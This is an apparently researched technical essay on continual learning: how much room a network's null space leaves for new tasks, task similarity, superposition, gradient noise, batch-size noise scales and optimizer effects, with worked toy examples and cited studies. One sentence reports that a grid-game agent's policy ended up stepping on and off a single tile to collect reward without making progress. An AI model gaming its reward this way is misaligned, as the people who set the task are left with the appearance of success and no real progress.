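*Learning in the Null Space* reports that each update uses up a constant fraction of the room left by the one before. The ratio was 0.78 to 0.85 per task in four sequences on a model with 1.7 billion weights. In two sequences on a model with 8 billion, it was 0.64 to 0.72 and fell as the sequence went on. The wording suggests that the ratio is the share an update consumes, but that doesn't fit the paper's own limit on lifetime capacity, which is 231% to 339% of what the first task stored. If every update consumed 78%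 of the remaining room and stored knowledge in proportion, the total stored could be at most 128% of the first update's share. If 78% remained instead, the total would be 1/(1 − 0.78), or 4.5 times the first.

The reported limits are about half of 1/(1 − ratio) at both ends of the range, so the ratio behaves like the share of room that remains after each update. The sequence the paper quotes, with a limit of 292%, then has a ratio of about 0.825. Each update would use about 17.5% of the remaining room, leaving about 38% of the original room after five updates.

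The ratio depends on the training recipe as well as on the weights. Inside the same cells, an update that could change each weight separately was able to store 2.4 to 3.5 times as much as one restricted to a matrix of rank 64. On a published model, the same recipe stored more per unit of room as the sequence went on, so the limit doesn't hold everywhere. Rounding the updated weights to new codes restores the room, but it produces a different file. In a six-task run on the 8-billion-weight model, Liu and colleagues did this after every second task and replayed old material throughout. The model kept at least 94% of what it had first learned on every earlier task, but the share it learned of each new task fell from 0.761 to 0.376. Since the rounding had restored the room along the way, the cells were probably not the only limit.

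### Tasks that share structure

In the strictest version of the capacity argument, a new task can use only the directions perpendicular to those that earlier tasks use. The clearest exception is a new task that needs what the network already learned from an earlier one. In the two-weight network, for example, a new task with input (2, 2) and target 2 lies entirely in the protected direction, but the network already solves it.

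A change in a protected direction can also help both tasks if the old one is not yet fully learned. If the weights are at (0.4, 0.4), the old task's sum is 0.8 instead of 1. A new task that requires w1 = 1 pushes w1 up, and the old loss falls to zero when w1 reaches 0.6. Raising w1 further increases the old loss again. Once the old task is fully learned, no change can lower its training loss, and the new task benefits by having a better starting point.

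Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, worked out how large these effects are in a linear network that learns two tasks in sequence. Both tasks produce their inputs and targets from the same few hidden variables. Let p be the correlation between the ways the two tasks turn hidden variables into inputs (feature similarity), and q the correlation between the ways they turn them into targets (readout similarity). Hiratani finds

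transfer = p(2q − p)

retention = 1 − p²(p² − 2pq + 1)

Transfer is the improvement on the new task that comes from training on the old one alone. Retention is how much better the final network does on the old task than an untrained network. A value of 1 means no error, 0 means the same error as an untrained network, and a negative value means more error.

| Feature similarity p | Readout similarity q | Transfer | Retention |
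|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Only the first row fits the strict picture, in which the old task neither helps the new one nor is harmed by it. With half-similar features and identical readouts, the new task starts with 75% of its error already removed, and learning it harms the old task by about 6%. These formulas describe sequential training, in which the new task overwrites the network's response to any input in the span of its own inputs. Training on a mixture of both tasks would remove that harm, because some weights solve both. In the last row, the two tasks require unrelated outputs for the same inputs, so no training schedule can satisfy both.

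Trained nonlinear networks follow the same ordering. When Hiratani shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits between tasks, retention stayed high. When the mapping to the targets changed instead, transfer and retention both fell below chance. Bindra and Panwar took an 18-layer network already trained on photographs and trained it on 20 new examples at a time, updating only the block of layers where this did the least damage. Accuracy on the old task fell 30.4 points when familiar classes were given each other's labels, and 1.1 points when classes the network had never seen were given old labels.

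### Following a curved set of solutions

The network that needs w1·w2 = 1 also shows how far training can get from the directions that were free at the start. At (1, 1), the null direction is (1, −1). Moving along it in a straight line to (1.5, 0.5) lowers the product to 0.75 and raises the loss to 0.031. If training corrects the product on the way, the weights can follow the curve of exact solutions through (1.5, 0.667) to (4, 0.25). The total change is then (3, −0.75), of which 1.59 lies along the initially protected direction (1, 1), even though the weights moved only in the direction that was free at each point.

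A new task that requires w1 = 4 can therefore be learned without loss on the old one, although a straight null-space step would fail. The solutions still form a one-dimensional curve, so the bend doesn't add a second free direction. If a third task required a particular value of w2, that value would have to be compatible with the first two tasks.

Huang and colleagues measured how well a network stays on such a set. In their memory networks, a walk with large null-space steps ended with 6.6 times the starting loss when nothing corrected it, and 3.6 times when twelve restoring steps followed each null-space step. Taking smaller null-space steps protected the network better than correcting large ones afterwards. Recomputing the null space more often also lowered the loss, and without it, large steps could make the loss blow up.

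Moving along a flat direction of the Hessian can still change the task loss, because training usually stops while a small slope remains. Huang and colleagues followed the worst-case flat direction for 300 steps. When they tried to hold only the task loss steady, it grew about tenfold, and the leftover slope accounted for far more of the drift than the curvature did. When they held the network's outputs steady instead, the task loss stayed within 10% of its starting value.

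They also moved the 22-million-weight image classifier along its solution set while making its internal activity as different from the original as possible. The weight vector moved by only 1.3% of its length, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one percentage point, but the internal activity became less similar to the original than an untrained network's. A small change in the weights can therefore allow a large change in internal activity. This is indirect evidence that a new task could use that freedom, because the walks along solution sets were steered towards different representations, dynamics or behaviour. Huang and colleagues only suggest a second task as a possible goal.

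How many predictions a walk preserves also depends on what it holds fixed. On 512 images, keeping all 1,000 outputs per image steady preserved more than 99% of the classifier's original predictions on those images. Keeping only the average loss steady, a single condition, preserved about 80%, because gains on some images could offset errors on others. Mixture training protects the loss, so it also lets gains on some old examples offset errors on others.

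In a grid game that rewards an agent for entering arrow tiles clockwise, Huang and colleagues started ten walks from policies that circled the track as intended, preserving only the reward along the way. Three of the walks ended in a policy that stepped on and off one tile, collecting the same reward without making progress.

### Packing features that rarely occur together

A space of n dimensions has at most n perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. When n = 512, it has room for at least 100,000 directions with no two having a cosine above 0.3. A network that represents each feature (some property of its input) as a direction in its activity can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, with some overlap between them. Researchers call this superposition. Elhage and colleagues studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using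 small networks that had to compress several features into fewer units and then recover them.

With five features and two units, the network kept more features when each was active less often. When all five were always active, it kept only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

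The pentagon works because of the ReLU at the output. A feature that is active alone produces a small positive signal, 0.31 of its own size, on its two neighbours and a negative signal on the other two. A negative offset cancels the positive signals, and the ReLU removes the negative ones. Errors arise only when two or more features are active together, which happens on about 8% of inputs if each is active 10% of the time, and on 81% if each is active half the time. Linear networks in the same experiments did not superpose features.

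The free share (n − r)/n can understate the room for a new task, because a new feature can share dimensions with old ones if they rarely appear together. Those dimensions have low curvature in the average loss, since an old feature that appears in one example in a thousand adds only a thousandth of the curvature it would add if it were always present. The damage from sharing is small on average but can be large on the few old examples where both features appear.

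### When the strict claim holds

In a linear network there is an exact condition for learning something new at no cost to the old tasks. Bindra and Panwar hold the layers below a given layer fixed and compare the new example's input to that layer, z, with the old inputs, which form the columns of a matrix Z. If z lies in the span of the old inputs, any change to this layer and those above it that moves the new output by Δ causes interference of at least

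‖Δ‖² / (zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁺z)

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, an inverse that ignores directions with no old input. If z has any part outside the span, some change to this one layer moves the new output by Δ and causes no interference at all, as long as the layers above can produce Δ. In the two-weight network, the input (1, 0) lies outside the span of (1, 1), so a free solution exists. The input (2, 2) lies inside it, and moving its output by 1 has to move the old output by 0.5, which gives interference of 0.25.

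The strict claim therefore holds for linear layers, and for ReLU networks as long as all the examples activate the same units. In both cases, the old tasks must be fully learned and their outputs must stay exactly the same. Ordinary gradient steps don't find the free solution, because they move the weights along all of z rather than only the part outside the span. In random three-layer linear networks, the free solution caused interference at the level of rounding error, while the standard one-step rule caused interference between 0.39 and 7.0.

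Training several layers at once can cause interference even when the new input is perpendicular to every old one. Suppose a two-layer network sends old inputs to an output through a path with weight 1 in each layer, and a new input has to reach the same output with strength 1. Gradient descent increases both the new first-layer connection p and the shared second-layer weight a, keeping a² − p² at 1. Fitting the new example requires a·p = 1, so training ends at a = 1.27 and p = 0.79, and every old output along that path grows by 27%. Training only the first layer avoids this interference.

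Such protection can limit how well a network learns the new task. Bindra and Panwar trained networks on the digits 0 to 4, then on examples of the digits 5 to 9 with the same labels, without replaying any old examples. Training all layers cut accuracy on the old digits by 23.8 points, while training only the first layer cut it by 0.7. But on unseen examples of the new digits, accuracy rose from 38.3% before training to only 48% with the first layer alone, compared with 59% with all layers.

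When the new images were made exactly perpendicular to the old ones, training the first layer did not reduce performance on the old digits. But the networks learned the particular new examples they were trained on without learning the categories, and their accuracy on unseen new images was 12%, below the 20% expected from guessing.

Gradient descent can also be slow to find the room that exists. If both the new input and the required output are perpendicular to everything the network has learned, a linear network with three or more layers gets no gradient from the new example, because the example's activity never reaches the upper layers and its error never reaches the lower ones. A coordinated change across all layers would still fit the example without interference.

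When gradient descent starts from small leftover weights along an unused path, halving those weights roughly doubles the learning time in a three-layer network and quadruples it in a four-layer one. In one three-layer test, learning along the unused path took 19.2 units of training time. When the leftover weights pointed in random directions, learning took only 6.5 to 8.9 units but, unlike learning along the unused path, it disturbed the old outputs on the way.

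## How does gradient noise lengthen the learning of a new task?

Even without noise, the two-weight network learned its new task 200 times more slowly in the mixture than alone. Gradient noise slows learning further in two ways. In the protected directions, it keeps pushing the weights away from the old solution, which limits the step size. In the free directions, it can obscure the new task's small pull with random movement. The estimates below are illustrative. They treat each direction separately, assume plain gradient descent near the old solution, and use round numbers, so they are a better guide to how learning time scales than to how long a real run takes.

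### How much of the pull is usable?

Suppose that k of a network's d directions are free and the new task's pull g points in a random direction. A random vector has the same expected squared component in every direction, so on average k/d of the pull's squared length |g|² lies in the free ones. One step lowers the new task's loss by ηε times the squared length of the part of the pull in the free directions, where ε is the task's share of the data. The loss therefore falls d/k times more slowly than if every direction were free.

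In the earlier example of a layer with 112 free directions out of 512, the usable share is 22%, and chance rarely shifts it by more than about five percentage points. A 22% share makes learning 4.6 times slower. If ε is also 0.01, the new task takes about 460 times as many steps as it would alone.

The gradients of real tasks don't point in random directions. In the upper layers of Bindra and Panwar's image network, only about 6% of the energy of unfamiliar photographs lay outside the space that the old photographs used. A layer's gradient is the output error times the input, so projecting it onto the free directions would also keep about 6% of its squared length, and learning would be about 17 times slower. A task with very unfamiliar inputs could be learned faster than the random estimate implies.

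A higher learning rate η would shorten all of these times in proportion. Without noise, the only limit on η is that η times the curvature must stay below 2, but noise usually sets a tighter limit.

### Jitter in the protected directions

Take one protected direction with curvature h, and let s² be the variance of the gradient noise along it at each step. With a for the displacement from the old solution and ξ for the noise, a step gives

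a → (1 − ηh)a + ηξ

The new task's share is small here, so this leaves out its pull and the factor 1 − ε. Each step shrinks the old displacement and adds a fresh random one. Since the two are independent, their variances add, and the variance V of the displacement settles where

V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²s²

The solution is V = ηs²/(h(2 − ηh)). The average rise in the old tasks' loss is ½hV, so

cost = ηs²/(2(2 − ηh)) ≈ ηs²/4 when ηh is small

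When ηh is small, noise of a given size adds about the same loss in every protected direction, however steep. The weights stray less in a steeper direction, but each unit of distance raises the loss more, and the two effects cancel. At ηh = 1 the added loss is twice the approximate value, and it grows without limit as ηh approaches 2.

We can check the estimate on the two-weight network. Its old task had two examples with targets 0.9 and 1.1, so a batch of one gives a gradient of ±0.1 on each weight. The noise variance along the protected direction is 0.02, so with η = 0.1 the estimate is 0.0005. The exact value is 0.00056, slightly higher because ηh is 0.2 here rather than negligible.

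With p protected directions, noise variance σ² per example in each and a batch of B examples, s² is σ²/B and the total cost is pησ²/(4B). If the old tasks can tolerate a rise of Λ in their loss, the learning rate can be at most

η = 4ΛB/(pσ²)

Suppose a network has 900 protected directions and 100 free ones, with σ² = 1 and B = 1,000. The new task has ε = 0.01 and a curvature of 1 along its own pull. A tenth of the pull's squared length lies in the free directions, so the new task's error shrinks with a time constant of 1/(η × 0.01 × 0.1) = 1,000/η steps.

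| Rise in old loss allowed | Largest learning rate | Time constant of the new task (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.089 | 11,250 |
| 0.01 | 0.044 | 22,500 |
| 0.001 | 0.0044 | 225,000 |

Protecting the old tasks ten times more strictly makes the new task take ten times as long to learn. Doubling the batch size allows twice the learning rate and halves the number of steps, so the network processes the same number of examples. Fine-tuning involves the same tradeoff between learning rate and forgetting.

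The cap is less severe than it appears in the table if the learning rate can fall later in training. After a cut in η, the jitter shrinks to its new level within roughly 1/(2ηh) steps, so a run can learn the new task during a noisy phase and then reduce the noise. This only helps if the network learns the task before the cut, because learning in the free directions also slows down afterwards.

Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, derive a closely related cost. They compare a network that trains on a mixture of all tasks so far with one that starts afresh on each task and trains on nothing else. For quadratic losses, the mixture-trained network's extra loss on the current task, once both networks have converged, is

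bias + (η/4B) × task diversity

The bias arises because the joint solution is a compromise between tasks. Task diversity is the sum of the separate tasks' squared gradients at that compromise, each weighted by the task's share. The gradients cancel on average, but they act as noise because a random batch can overrepresent some tasks. If the two-weight network's examples with targets 0.9 and 1.1 count as separate tasks, the bias is 0.005 and the second term is 0.0005, the same extra loss from jitter as before.

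### Drift against a random walk

In a free direction nothing pulls the weights back, so neither the push nor the noise dies away. After T steps, the new task's push has moved the weights by ηεgT, where g is now the pull along that direction. Independent noise of variance s² per step has moved them by a random amount with a standard deviation of ηs√T. The push grows faster and overtakes the noise after

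T = s²/(ε²g²) steps

The learning rate η cancels because it scales movement from the pull and from the noise equally. A smaller η therefore doesn't make the pull easier to distinguish from the noise in a flat direction, though it does reduce jitter in a protected one.

The answer depends on whose noise reaches the direction. Let σ² be the variance that one example adds along it. If only the new task's examples add noise, a batch contains εB of them on average, and s² is εσ²/B. The time is then

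T = σ²/(Bεg²)

In these steps the network sees TBε = σ²/g² new examples, a number that doesn't depend on their share of the data. A rare task has to wait longer for its examples but doesn't need more of them. If the old tasks add noise of the same size in this direction, every example in the batch contributes, s² is about σ²/B, and

T = σ²/(Bε²g²)

For σ²/g² = 10,000 and B = 1,000, the two cases compare as follows.

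| New task's share ε | Steps with its own noise only | Steps with old-task noise as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |

At ε = 0.01, the network needs 10,000 new examples in the first case and a million in the second for the push to equal one standard deviation of the noise. For the push to reach two standard deviations takes four times as many steps. The calculation assumes a constant pull, an exactly flat direction and independent batches. It also leaves out the extra noise from the varying number of new examples per batch, which is negligible when σ² is much larger than g².

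The result depends little on the assumption of a constant pull. Suppose instead that the pull fades as the network learns, and that the weights start a distance D from the new task's solution along the free direction. In the theory of Lanzillota and colleagues, the average extra loss over N steps has a start-up part of about D²/(4ηεN) and a noise part of ηs²/(4ε). Raising the learning rate η shrinks the start-up part but increases the noise part. With the best learning rate and only the new task's noise, the total is Dσ/(2√(εNB)), where εNB is the number of new examples. If old-task noise leaks in, the total is 1/√ε times larger, and reaching the same loss takes 1/ε times as many steps, as in the table.

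### The gradient noise scale

The quantity σ²/g² has a well-known relative. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, ask how much one step can lower the loss when the gradient comes from a batch of B examples. With G for the true gradient of the training loss and Σ for the covariance of the gradients of single examples, a quadratic approximation gives the best possible gain as

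gain = (largest gain) / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Doubling the batch size B nearly doubles the progress per step when B is far below the noise scale B_noise, but adds almost nothing when B is far above it. The best learning rate shrinks by the same factor as the progress per step. If the curvature were the same in every direction, B_noise would reduce to tr(Σ)/|G|², which is far easier to measure.

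For the new task's part of the gradient in one free direction, this ratio is σ²/(εg²), which is a million examples when ε = 0.01 and only the new task's noise is counted. The batch of 1,000 is a thousandth of that, so the push needs 1,000 steps to emerge from the noise. With old-task noise, the ratio is 100 million.

McCandlish and colleagues note that different components of a network's gradient can have very different noise scales. A batch that is large enough for the mixture of tasks as a whole may be far too small for one rare task in it. They also expected the noise scale to rise during training, because the gradient shrinks near a minimum while the noise stays about the same, and it did in their experiments. Across their tasks, the largest useful batch ranged from 20 examples for a small image model to more than 10 million observations for agents playing Dota 2. The simplified noise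 scale usually predicted this size to within an order of magnitude.

The spring picture shows why the overall figure is a poor guide to learning a new task. In a protected direction with curvature h, jitter alone produces a squared gradient of h²V, or about ηhσ²/(2B). If the network has nothing else left to learn and every protected direction has the same curvature, tr(Σ)/|G|² is 2B/(ηh). With η = 0.1, h = 1 and B = 1,000, this is 20,000, however strong the noise is. The figure then reflects the training settings rather than how hard the remaining tasks are. McCandlish and colleagues describe this dependence as a "temperature" of training and recommend measuring the noise scale only near a well-tuned learning rate.

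*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same dependence in 433 training runs with models of 11 million to 1 billion parameters. For one language model, changing the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 changed the measured noise scale almost tenfold. When the learning rate suited the batch size, runs with batches up to 16 times larger followed similar curves. Models of different sizes also had similar noise scales at the same loss. The language models' noise scales reached about a million tokens.

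The evidence that the noise scale predicts the useful batch size is weaker. Aach and colleagues found that the noise scale tended to overestimate the useful batch size for image classification and underestimate it for generative models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the useful batch size directly in two language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They started short runs of 2 billion tokens from saved checkpoints and looked for the largest batch that didn't worsen the loss. This batch size started near zero, grew quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it didn't follow the same trend either.

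Merrill and colleagues point out that the simplified formula assumes plain gradient descent and equal curvature in all directions, while language models train with Adam and have very unequal curvature. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the simplified noise scale as a useful intuition for where larger batches stop helping, not as an exact estimate. The step counts above are also inexact, and the ratios between them are more reliable than the counts.

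### When does old-task noise stay out of the null space?

The hundredfold gap between the two cases at ε = 0.01 depends on whether old examples push the weights along the free direction. In a strict null space they don't. An old example's gradient is its output error times the slope of the output with respect to the weights. If moving the weights along a direction doesn't change the output for any old example, this slope is zero along that direction for each example, so both the average gradient and the noise are zero there. This is why the old task's noise in the two-weight network lay entirely along (1, 1).

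But the protection has to hold for each example, not just for the average loss. If two old examples have equal and opposite gradients, their average gradient is zero, but a batch containing only one of them still moves the weights. Old-task noise can therefore be large in directions where the average loss stays flat only because gains on some examples cancel losses on others.

Real networks have few exactly flat directions, so it matters how much noise the old examples add along nearly flat ones. If the errors on old examples are unrelated to the slopes of their outputs and have a mean square of r², the noise variance per example is r²h, proportional to the curvature h. The new task's own noise per example, averaged over the whole batch, is εr²κ if its errors are about as large and its curvature is κ. The two are equal at h ≈ εκ. The spring calculation gave the same threshold for a new task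 whose pull fades, with half of the displacement it needs surviving there. Under these assumptions, if a direction is flat enough for most of the new learning to last, the new task's own noise along it is also larger than the noise from old examples.

Errors on old tasks may not be small, though. A language model that has learned all it can from ordinary text still can't predict every next word, and each prediction error produces a gradient. If old-task noise in a free direction has a fraction f of the new task's variance per example, the time to learn the new task is about σ²(ε + f)/(Bε²g²). This is twice the time without old-task noise when f = ε, so an f of 1% doubles the time for a task with a share of 0.01, and an f of 0.1% doubles it for a task with a share of 0.001.

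The optimizer can also leak old-task noise into the free direction (1, −1). Adam rescales the step for each weight, so an old-task gradient along (1, 1) might become a step of (1, 0.5), which is 0.75 × (1, 1) plus 0.25 × (1, −1). Adam's scales change during training, so these movements along the free direction need not cancel and can build up. If the scales were fixed, later corrections would move the weights back along the same line. The leak is usually smaller than the full old-task noise, but even a small leak is enough to slow the learning of a rare task.

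### Slow drift among zero-loss solutions

Noise that stays entirely in the protected directions can still move the weights along the null space, if the null space curves. The network that multiplies its input by w1 and then by w2, and whose old task requires w1·w2 = 1, shows how. Let r be the error on the current example. The gradient is r·w2 for the first weight and r·w1 for the second, so one step gives

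w1 → w1 − ηr·w2 and w2 → w2 − ηr·w1

Squaring the new weights and subtracting, the terms in ηr cancel, and what remains is

w1² − w2² → (1 − η²r²)(w1² − w2²)

The imbalance between the weights shrinks whether the error is positive or negative. Suppose the noise in the targets has a standard deviation of 0.1 and η = 0.01. Jitter in the product then settles within tens of steps at most, but the imbalance takes about 1/(η² × 0.1²), or a million steps, to shrink to 37% of its size. Both weights end up near 1, although every pair with w1·w2 = 1 solves the old task equally well.

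Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, prove a general version of this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains on random batches. Near a connected set of solutions, noise makes the weights jitter across the set by a distance of about √η, and the jitter reaches a steady size in about 1/η steps. Because the loss isn't exactly quadratic, the jitter causes a small average push along the set. The push is proportional to the square of the jitter, so it is of order η, and multiplying it by the learning rate gives a speed of order η². No restoring force acts along the set, so the movement accumulates and becomes substantial after about 1/η² steps. If the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, as it is when the noise comes from random errors in the labels, the weights drift towards solutions with a smaller total curvature. In the example the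 total curvature is w1² + w2², which is smallest at (1, 1).

Their theorem treats two kinds of noise separately. Noise perpendicular to the solution set produces only the slow drift. Noise along the set, which is present when old-task noise leaks into a free direction, stays in the limiting equation as a random walk. Over 1/η² steps this walk covers a distance that doesn't depend on η, whereas a constant push from a new task covers εg/η. On this timescale, the push therefore moves the weights farther than the random walk does, unless the task is very rare or the learning rate is large.

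The drift still affects how much of its change a new task can keep. In the earlier section, a new task that required w1 = 4 led the weights along the curve to (4, 0.25). If that task has a share of 0.001, with the same η and noise as above, the drift pulls w1 down while the new examples pull it up, and the two balance when w1 is about 3.8. The shortfall is proportional to η, so at η = 0.001 the balance is at 3.98. If the new examples stop, the weights move slowly back towards (1, 1) and the network forgets the new task, even though its old training never pushed directly against the change. Changes in a curved null space last much longer than changes in the protected directions, but noise can eventually erase them.

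The drift can help a model learn from fewer examples. Li and colleagues study a model with more weights than data, whose correct answer depends on only a few of the d inputs. With noisy labels, SGD finds that answer from a number of examples proportional to the number of relevant inputs times the logarithm of d, whereas noise-free gradient descent from large starting weights needs a number proportional to d. Their theorem covers plain SGD in the limit of very small learning rates, and they leave Adam and momentum to future work.

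### Why weak skills take disproportionately longer

A mathematical model of learning many skills at once has the same scaling as the calculation with leaked noise. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) train a two-layer network to imitate a sum of many skills. Each skill p has a strength a_p and depends on one direction of the input, and all these directions are perpendicular. The network sees one new example per step.

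Each skill improves suddenly after a long plateau. Let m be the squared overlap between a unit in the network and a skill's direction, which starts at about 1/n for inputs with n numbers. In the simplest case, m grows at a rate of 8a·m², where a is the skill's strength. Growth is slow while m is small and speeds up as m increases, so most of the learning time passes before the loss falls noticeably. The plateau lasts about 1/(8a·m₀) units of training time, where m₀ is the starting value of m, so at a fixed learning rate a skill with a tenth of the strength takes ten times as long to learn.

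Noise adds a second factor. Over T steps, the random changes in m add up to about η√(T/n), and they must stay well below the starting value of 1/n or they will swamp the growth. Since the plateau takes T ≈ n/(ηa) steps, this holds only if η is at most about a/n². Substituting this learning rate back gives

T ≈ n³/a²

A weaker skill thus needs a smaller learning rate and also takes longer to learn at any given rate, so a skill with a tenth of the strength needs a hundred times as many examples. Ren and colleagues' full result has the same 1/a² dependence, with a higher power of n for harder skills. If skill p has strength p^(−0.8), as in their simulations, the hundredth skill takes about 40 times as long to learn as the first at a fixed learning rate, and needs about 1,600 times as many examples once the learning rate has to shrink.

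The 1/a² matches the 1/ε² of a rare task whose free direction receives old-task noise. In both cases, the pull weakens as the skill's strength or the task's share falls, but the noise doesn't. In Ren and colleagues' model, each example's gradient noise comes from the whole remaining error, so weak skills face as much noise as strong ones. They also observe that a learning rate suited to the strongest skills is too large for the weaker ones to be learned. The model has no old tasks opposing the learning of new ones, and the network has enough units to learn each skill, so the slowdown comes from noise and weak signals.

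### When noise reaches every weight

Gradient noise comes from examples, which gives it a structure that protects the null space. Biological synapses also fluctuate on their own. *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits* (Raman and O'Leary, 2018) analyzes how such fluctuations affect the best size for a network, without assuming a particular learning rule. The analysis splits each change in the synapses into a part that follows the gradient, a part that is irrelevant to the task but correlated across the network, and independent noise in every synapse. The second part includes changes caused by learning other tasks.

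A random change of fixed total length raises the error in proportion to tr(H)/N, where N is the number of synapses. Adding redundant synapses while keeping tr(H) in proportion to the gradient therefore reduces the harm from irrelevant changes, so a larger network learns faster and ends with a lower error. But each added synapse also adds its own independent noise, so the squared length of the noise grows with N. The benefit of redundancy is the larger effect in small networks and the added noise is the larger effect in large ones, so there is an optimal size.

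In their simulations, three networks of different sizes learned to imitate the same smaller network. Without synaptic noise, the larger ones learned faster and better. With a little synaptic noise, performance improved as networks grew to a certain size, then got worse. Their approximate formula implies that halving the noise in each synapse quadruples the optimal size, and that without synaptic noise the optimal size has no upper limit.

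Artificial neural networks don't have this unavoidable noise in their connections, as Raman and O'Leary point out, so it sets no optimal size for them. The gradient noise of old tasks is more like the irrelevant part of a synaptic change than like the independent synaptic noise, because it lies in the directions that the old examples use. Extra weights add free directions without adding noise to them, unless noise reaches every weight, for example because it is deliberately injected.

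### Can more noise help a network remember?

In *A Noise Optimum in Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning*, Howe (2026) tested injected noise in simulation. The networks learned a sequence of tasks without seeing old examples again, while a restoring force pulled the weights back towards the values that had solved earlier tasks. On a benchmark that presents handwritten digits in successive groups, retention of earlier tasks rose by 0.095 at the best noise level and fell again at higher levels. On a similar benchmark with pictures of clothing, the gain was 0.110.

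This result differs from the jitter calculation, where more noise is always worse, because Howe's rule strengthens the restoring force as the noise increases. He models one weight with a restoring gain θ, an interference push g from the new task and noise of strength σ. The average displacement is g/θ and the variance is σ²/(2θ). With a fixed gain, more noise increases the variance and leaves the average displacement unchanged. If the gain is cσ², with c constant, the average displacement is g/(cσ²), which falls as the noise rises, while the variance stays at 1/(2c), so retention improves. The model implies that the same strong gain without noise would preserve the old weights even better, since the variance would be zero.

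Howe's control experiments support this reading. A simpler rule, in which a linear restoring force grows with σ², recovered 0.071 of the 0.095 gain. A force of the same size that pointed in random directions gave no gain, and one that pointed consistently towards the wrong weights worsened retention on the clothing pictures. When the restoring gain was fixed, adding noise at the main rule's best level had no clear effect.

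The model also predicts that if strong noise harms new learning in proportion to σ², the best noise level should grow as the cube root of the interference g. Howe found that the best level did rise with interference, from 0.005 to 0.02 when each task rotated the digits by 25° instead of 10°. This implies an exponent of about 1.5, much larger than the predicted 1/3, and a second comparison gave about 0.5. The tested noise levels were a factor of two apart, too coarse to settle the exponent, and in the second comparison the number of tasks changed along with the interference. The data therefore support the prediction that the best noise level rises with interference, but not that it follows a cube root.

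Noise also failed to help when each task shuffled the digits' pixels differently, and the best noise level was zero. Noise still gave a small gain of 0.009 on rotated digits that caused about the same amount of forgetting, so the severity of forgetting can't explain the difference. Howe attributes it to the structure that rotated images share and shuffled ones lack, though he couldn't find a measure of shared structure that predicted the effect. The relative advantage over a fixed restoring gain also fell from 0.303 with 8 tasks to 0.071 with 32, on a benchmark that held the total amount of change constant. Training on stored old examples retained more than any of these rules.

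Lanzillota and colleagues tested their theory on larger benchmarks, comparing networks that trained on all tasks so far with networks that started afresh on each task. The figures are accuracies for the first two benchmarks and success rates for the third, averaged over all of training.

| Benchmark | Current task only | All tasks so far |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of ten classes, changing gradually from 2004 to 2014 | 0.465 | 0.681 |
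| Five unrelated image datasets | 0.470 | 0.430 |
| Ten robot-arm tasks | 0.514 | 0.274 |

Training on the mixture helped when the tasks were similar and hurt when they conflicted. The theory predicts that a mixture's advantage shrinks as tasks get longer, because the fresh network's start-up error is averaged over more steps while the mixture's bias and noise remain. If the mixture's error ends up higher on average, the fresh network does better beyond a critical task length, which equals the difference in accumulated start-up error divided by the lasting gap in error.

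For the gradually changing photographs, the mixture's advantage fell from 0.216 with 3,000 steps per task to 0.10 with 12,000. The lasting gap was close to zero, so the theory predicts that the advantage shrinks towards zero without reversing, which fits the trend. For the other two benchmarks, the mixture was already behind at the shortest task length tested. The experiments varied task length and the conflict between tasks but didn't isolate the effect of batch size, so they support the split between start-up loss and lasting loss more directly than the η/(4B) noise term. In quadratic simulations where the noise changed with the weights, the predicted losses shifted by an amount of order η, but the predicted boundary between helpful and harmful mixtures didn't move.

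## Can a common task slow a rare one even when their directions are orthogonal?

Under plain gradient descent, a common task can't slow a rare one if their gradients are orthogonal. The update is the sum of the tasks' gradients, each scaled by the task's share of the data, and orthogonal gradients have no component along each other. The rare task is then slow only because its own scaled gradient is small, and removing the common task would not speed it up. But most large networks train with optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the combined gradient separately for each weight. Where the common task has a large gradient on a weight, it largely determines how far and in which direction that weight moves, and the rare task's gradient on the same weight has little effect.

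### Two tasks on the same two weights

Suppose a network has two weights, w1 and w2, both starting at zero. A common task with 99% of the data requires w1 + w2 = 1, and a rare task with the other 1% requires w1 − w2 = 1. Their directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are orthogonal, and the weights (1, 0) solve both. With squared-error losses, the initial pull is (1.98, 1.98) from the common task and (0.02, −0.02) from the rare task, for a total of (2.00, 1.96).

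Gradient descent with η = 0.1 changes the weights by (0.200, 0.196). The rare task depends only on w1 − w2, which grows by 0.004 with or without the common task, so the rare task's error shrinks with the same time constant of 250 steps.

Sign descent moves every weight by the same fixed amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. With steps of 0.01, both weights rise by 0.01 at first, so w1 + w2 grows by 0.02 per step and w1 − w2 stays at zero. After about 50 steps, w1 + w2 is about 0.99 and the common task's gradient has shrunk below the rare task's. From then on w1 rises and w2 falls, and the rare task needs another 50 steps, finishing after about 100. Alone it would have needed 50, so the common task doubles its learning time. Raising the rare task's share of the data from 1% to 10% would hardly change the total.

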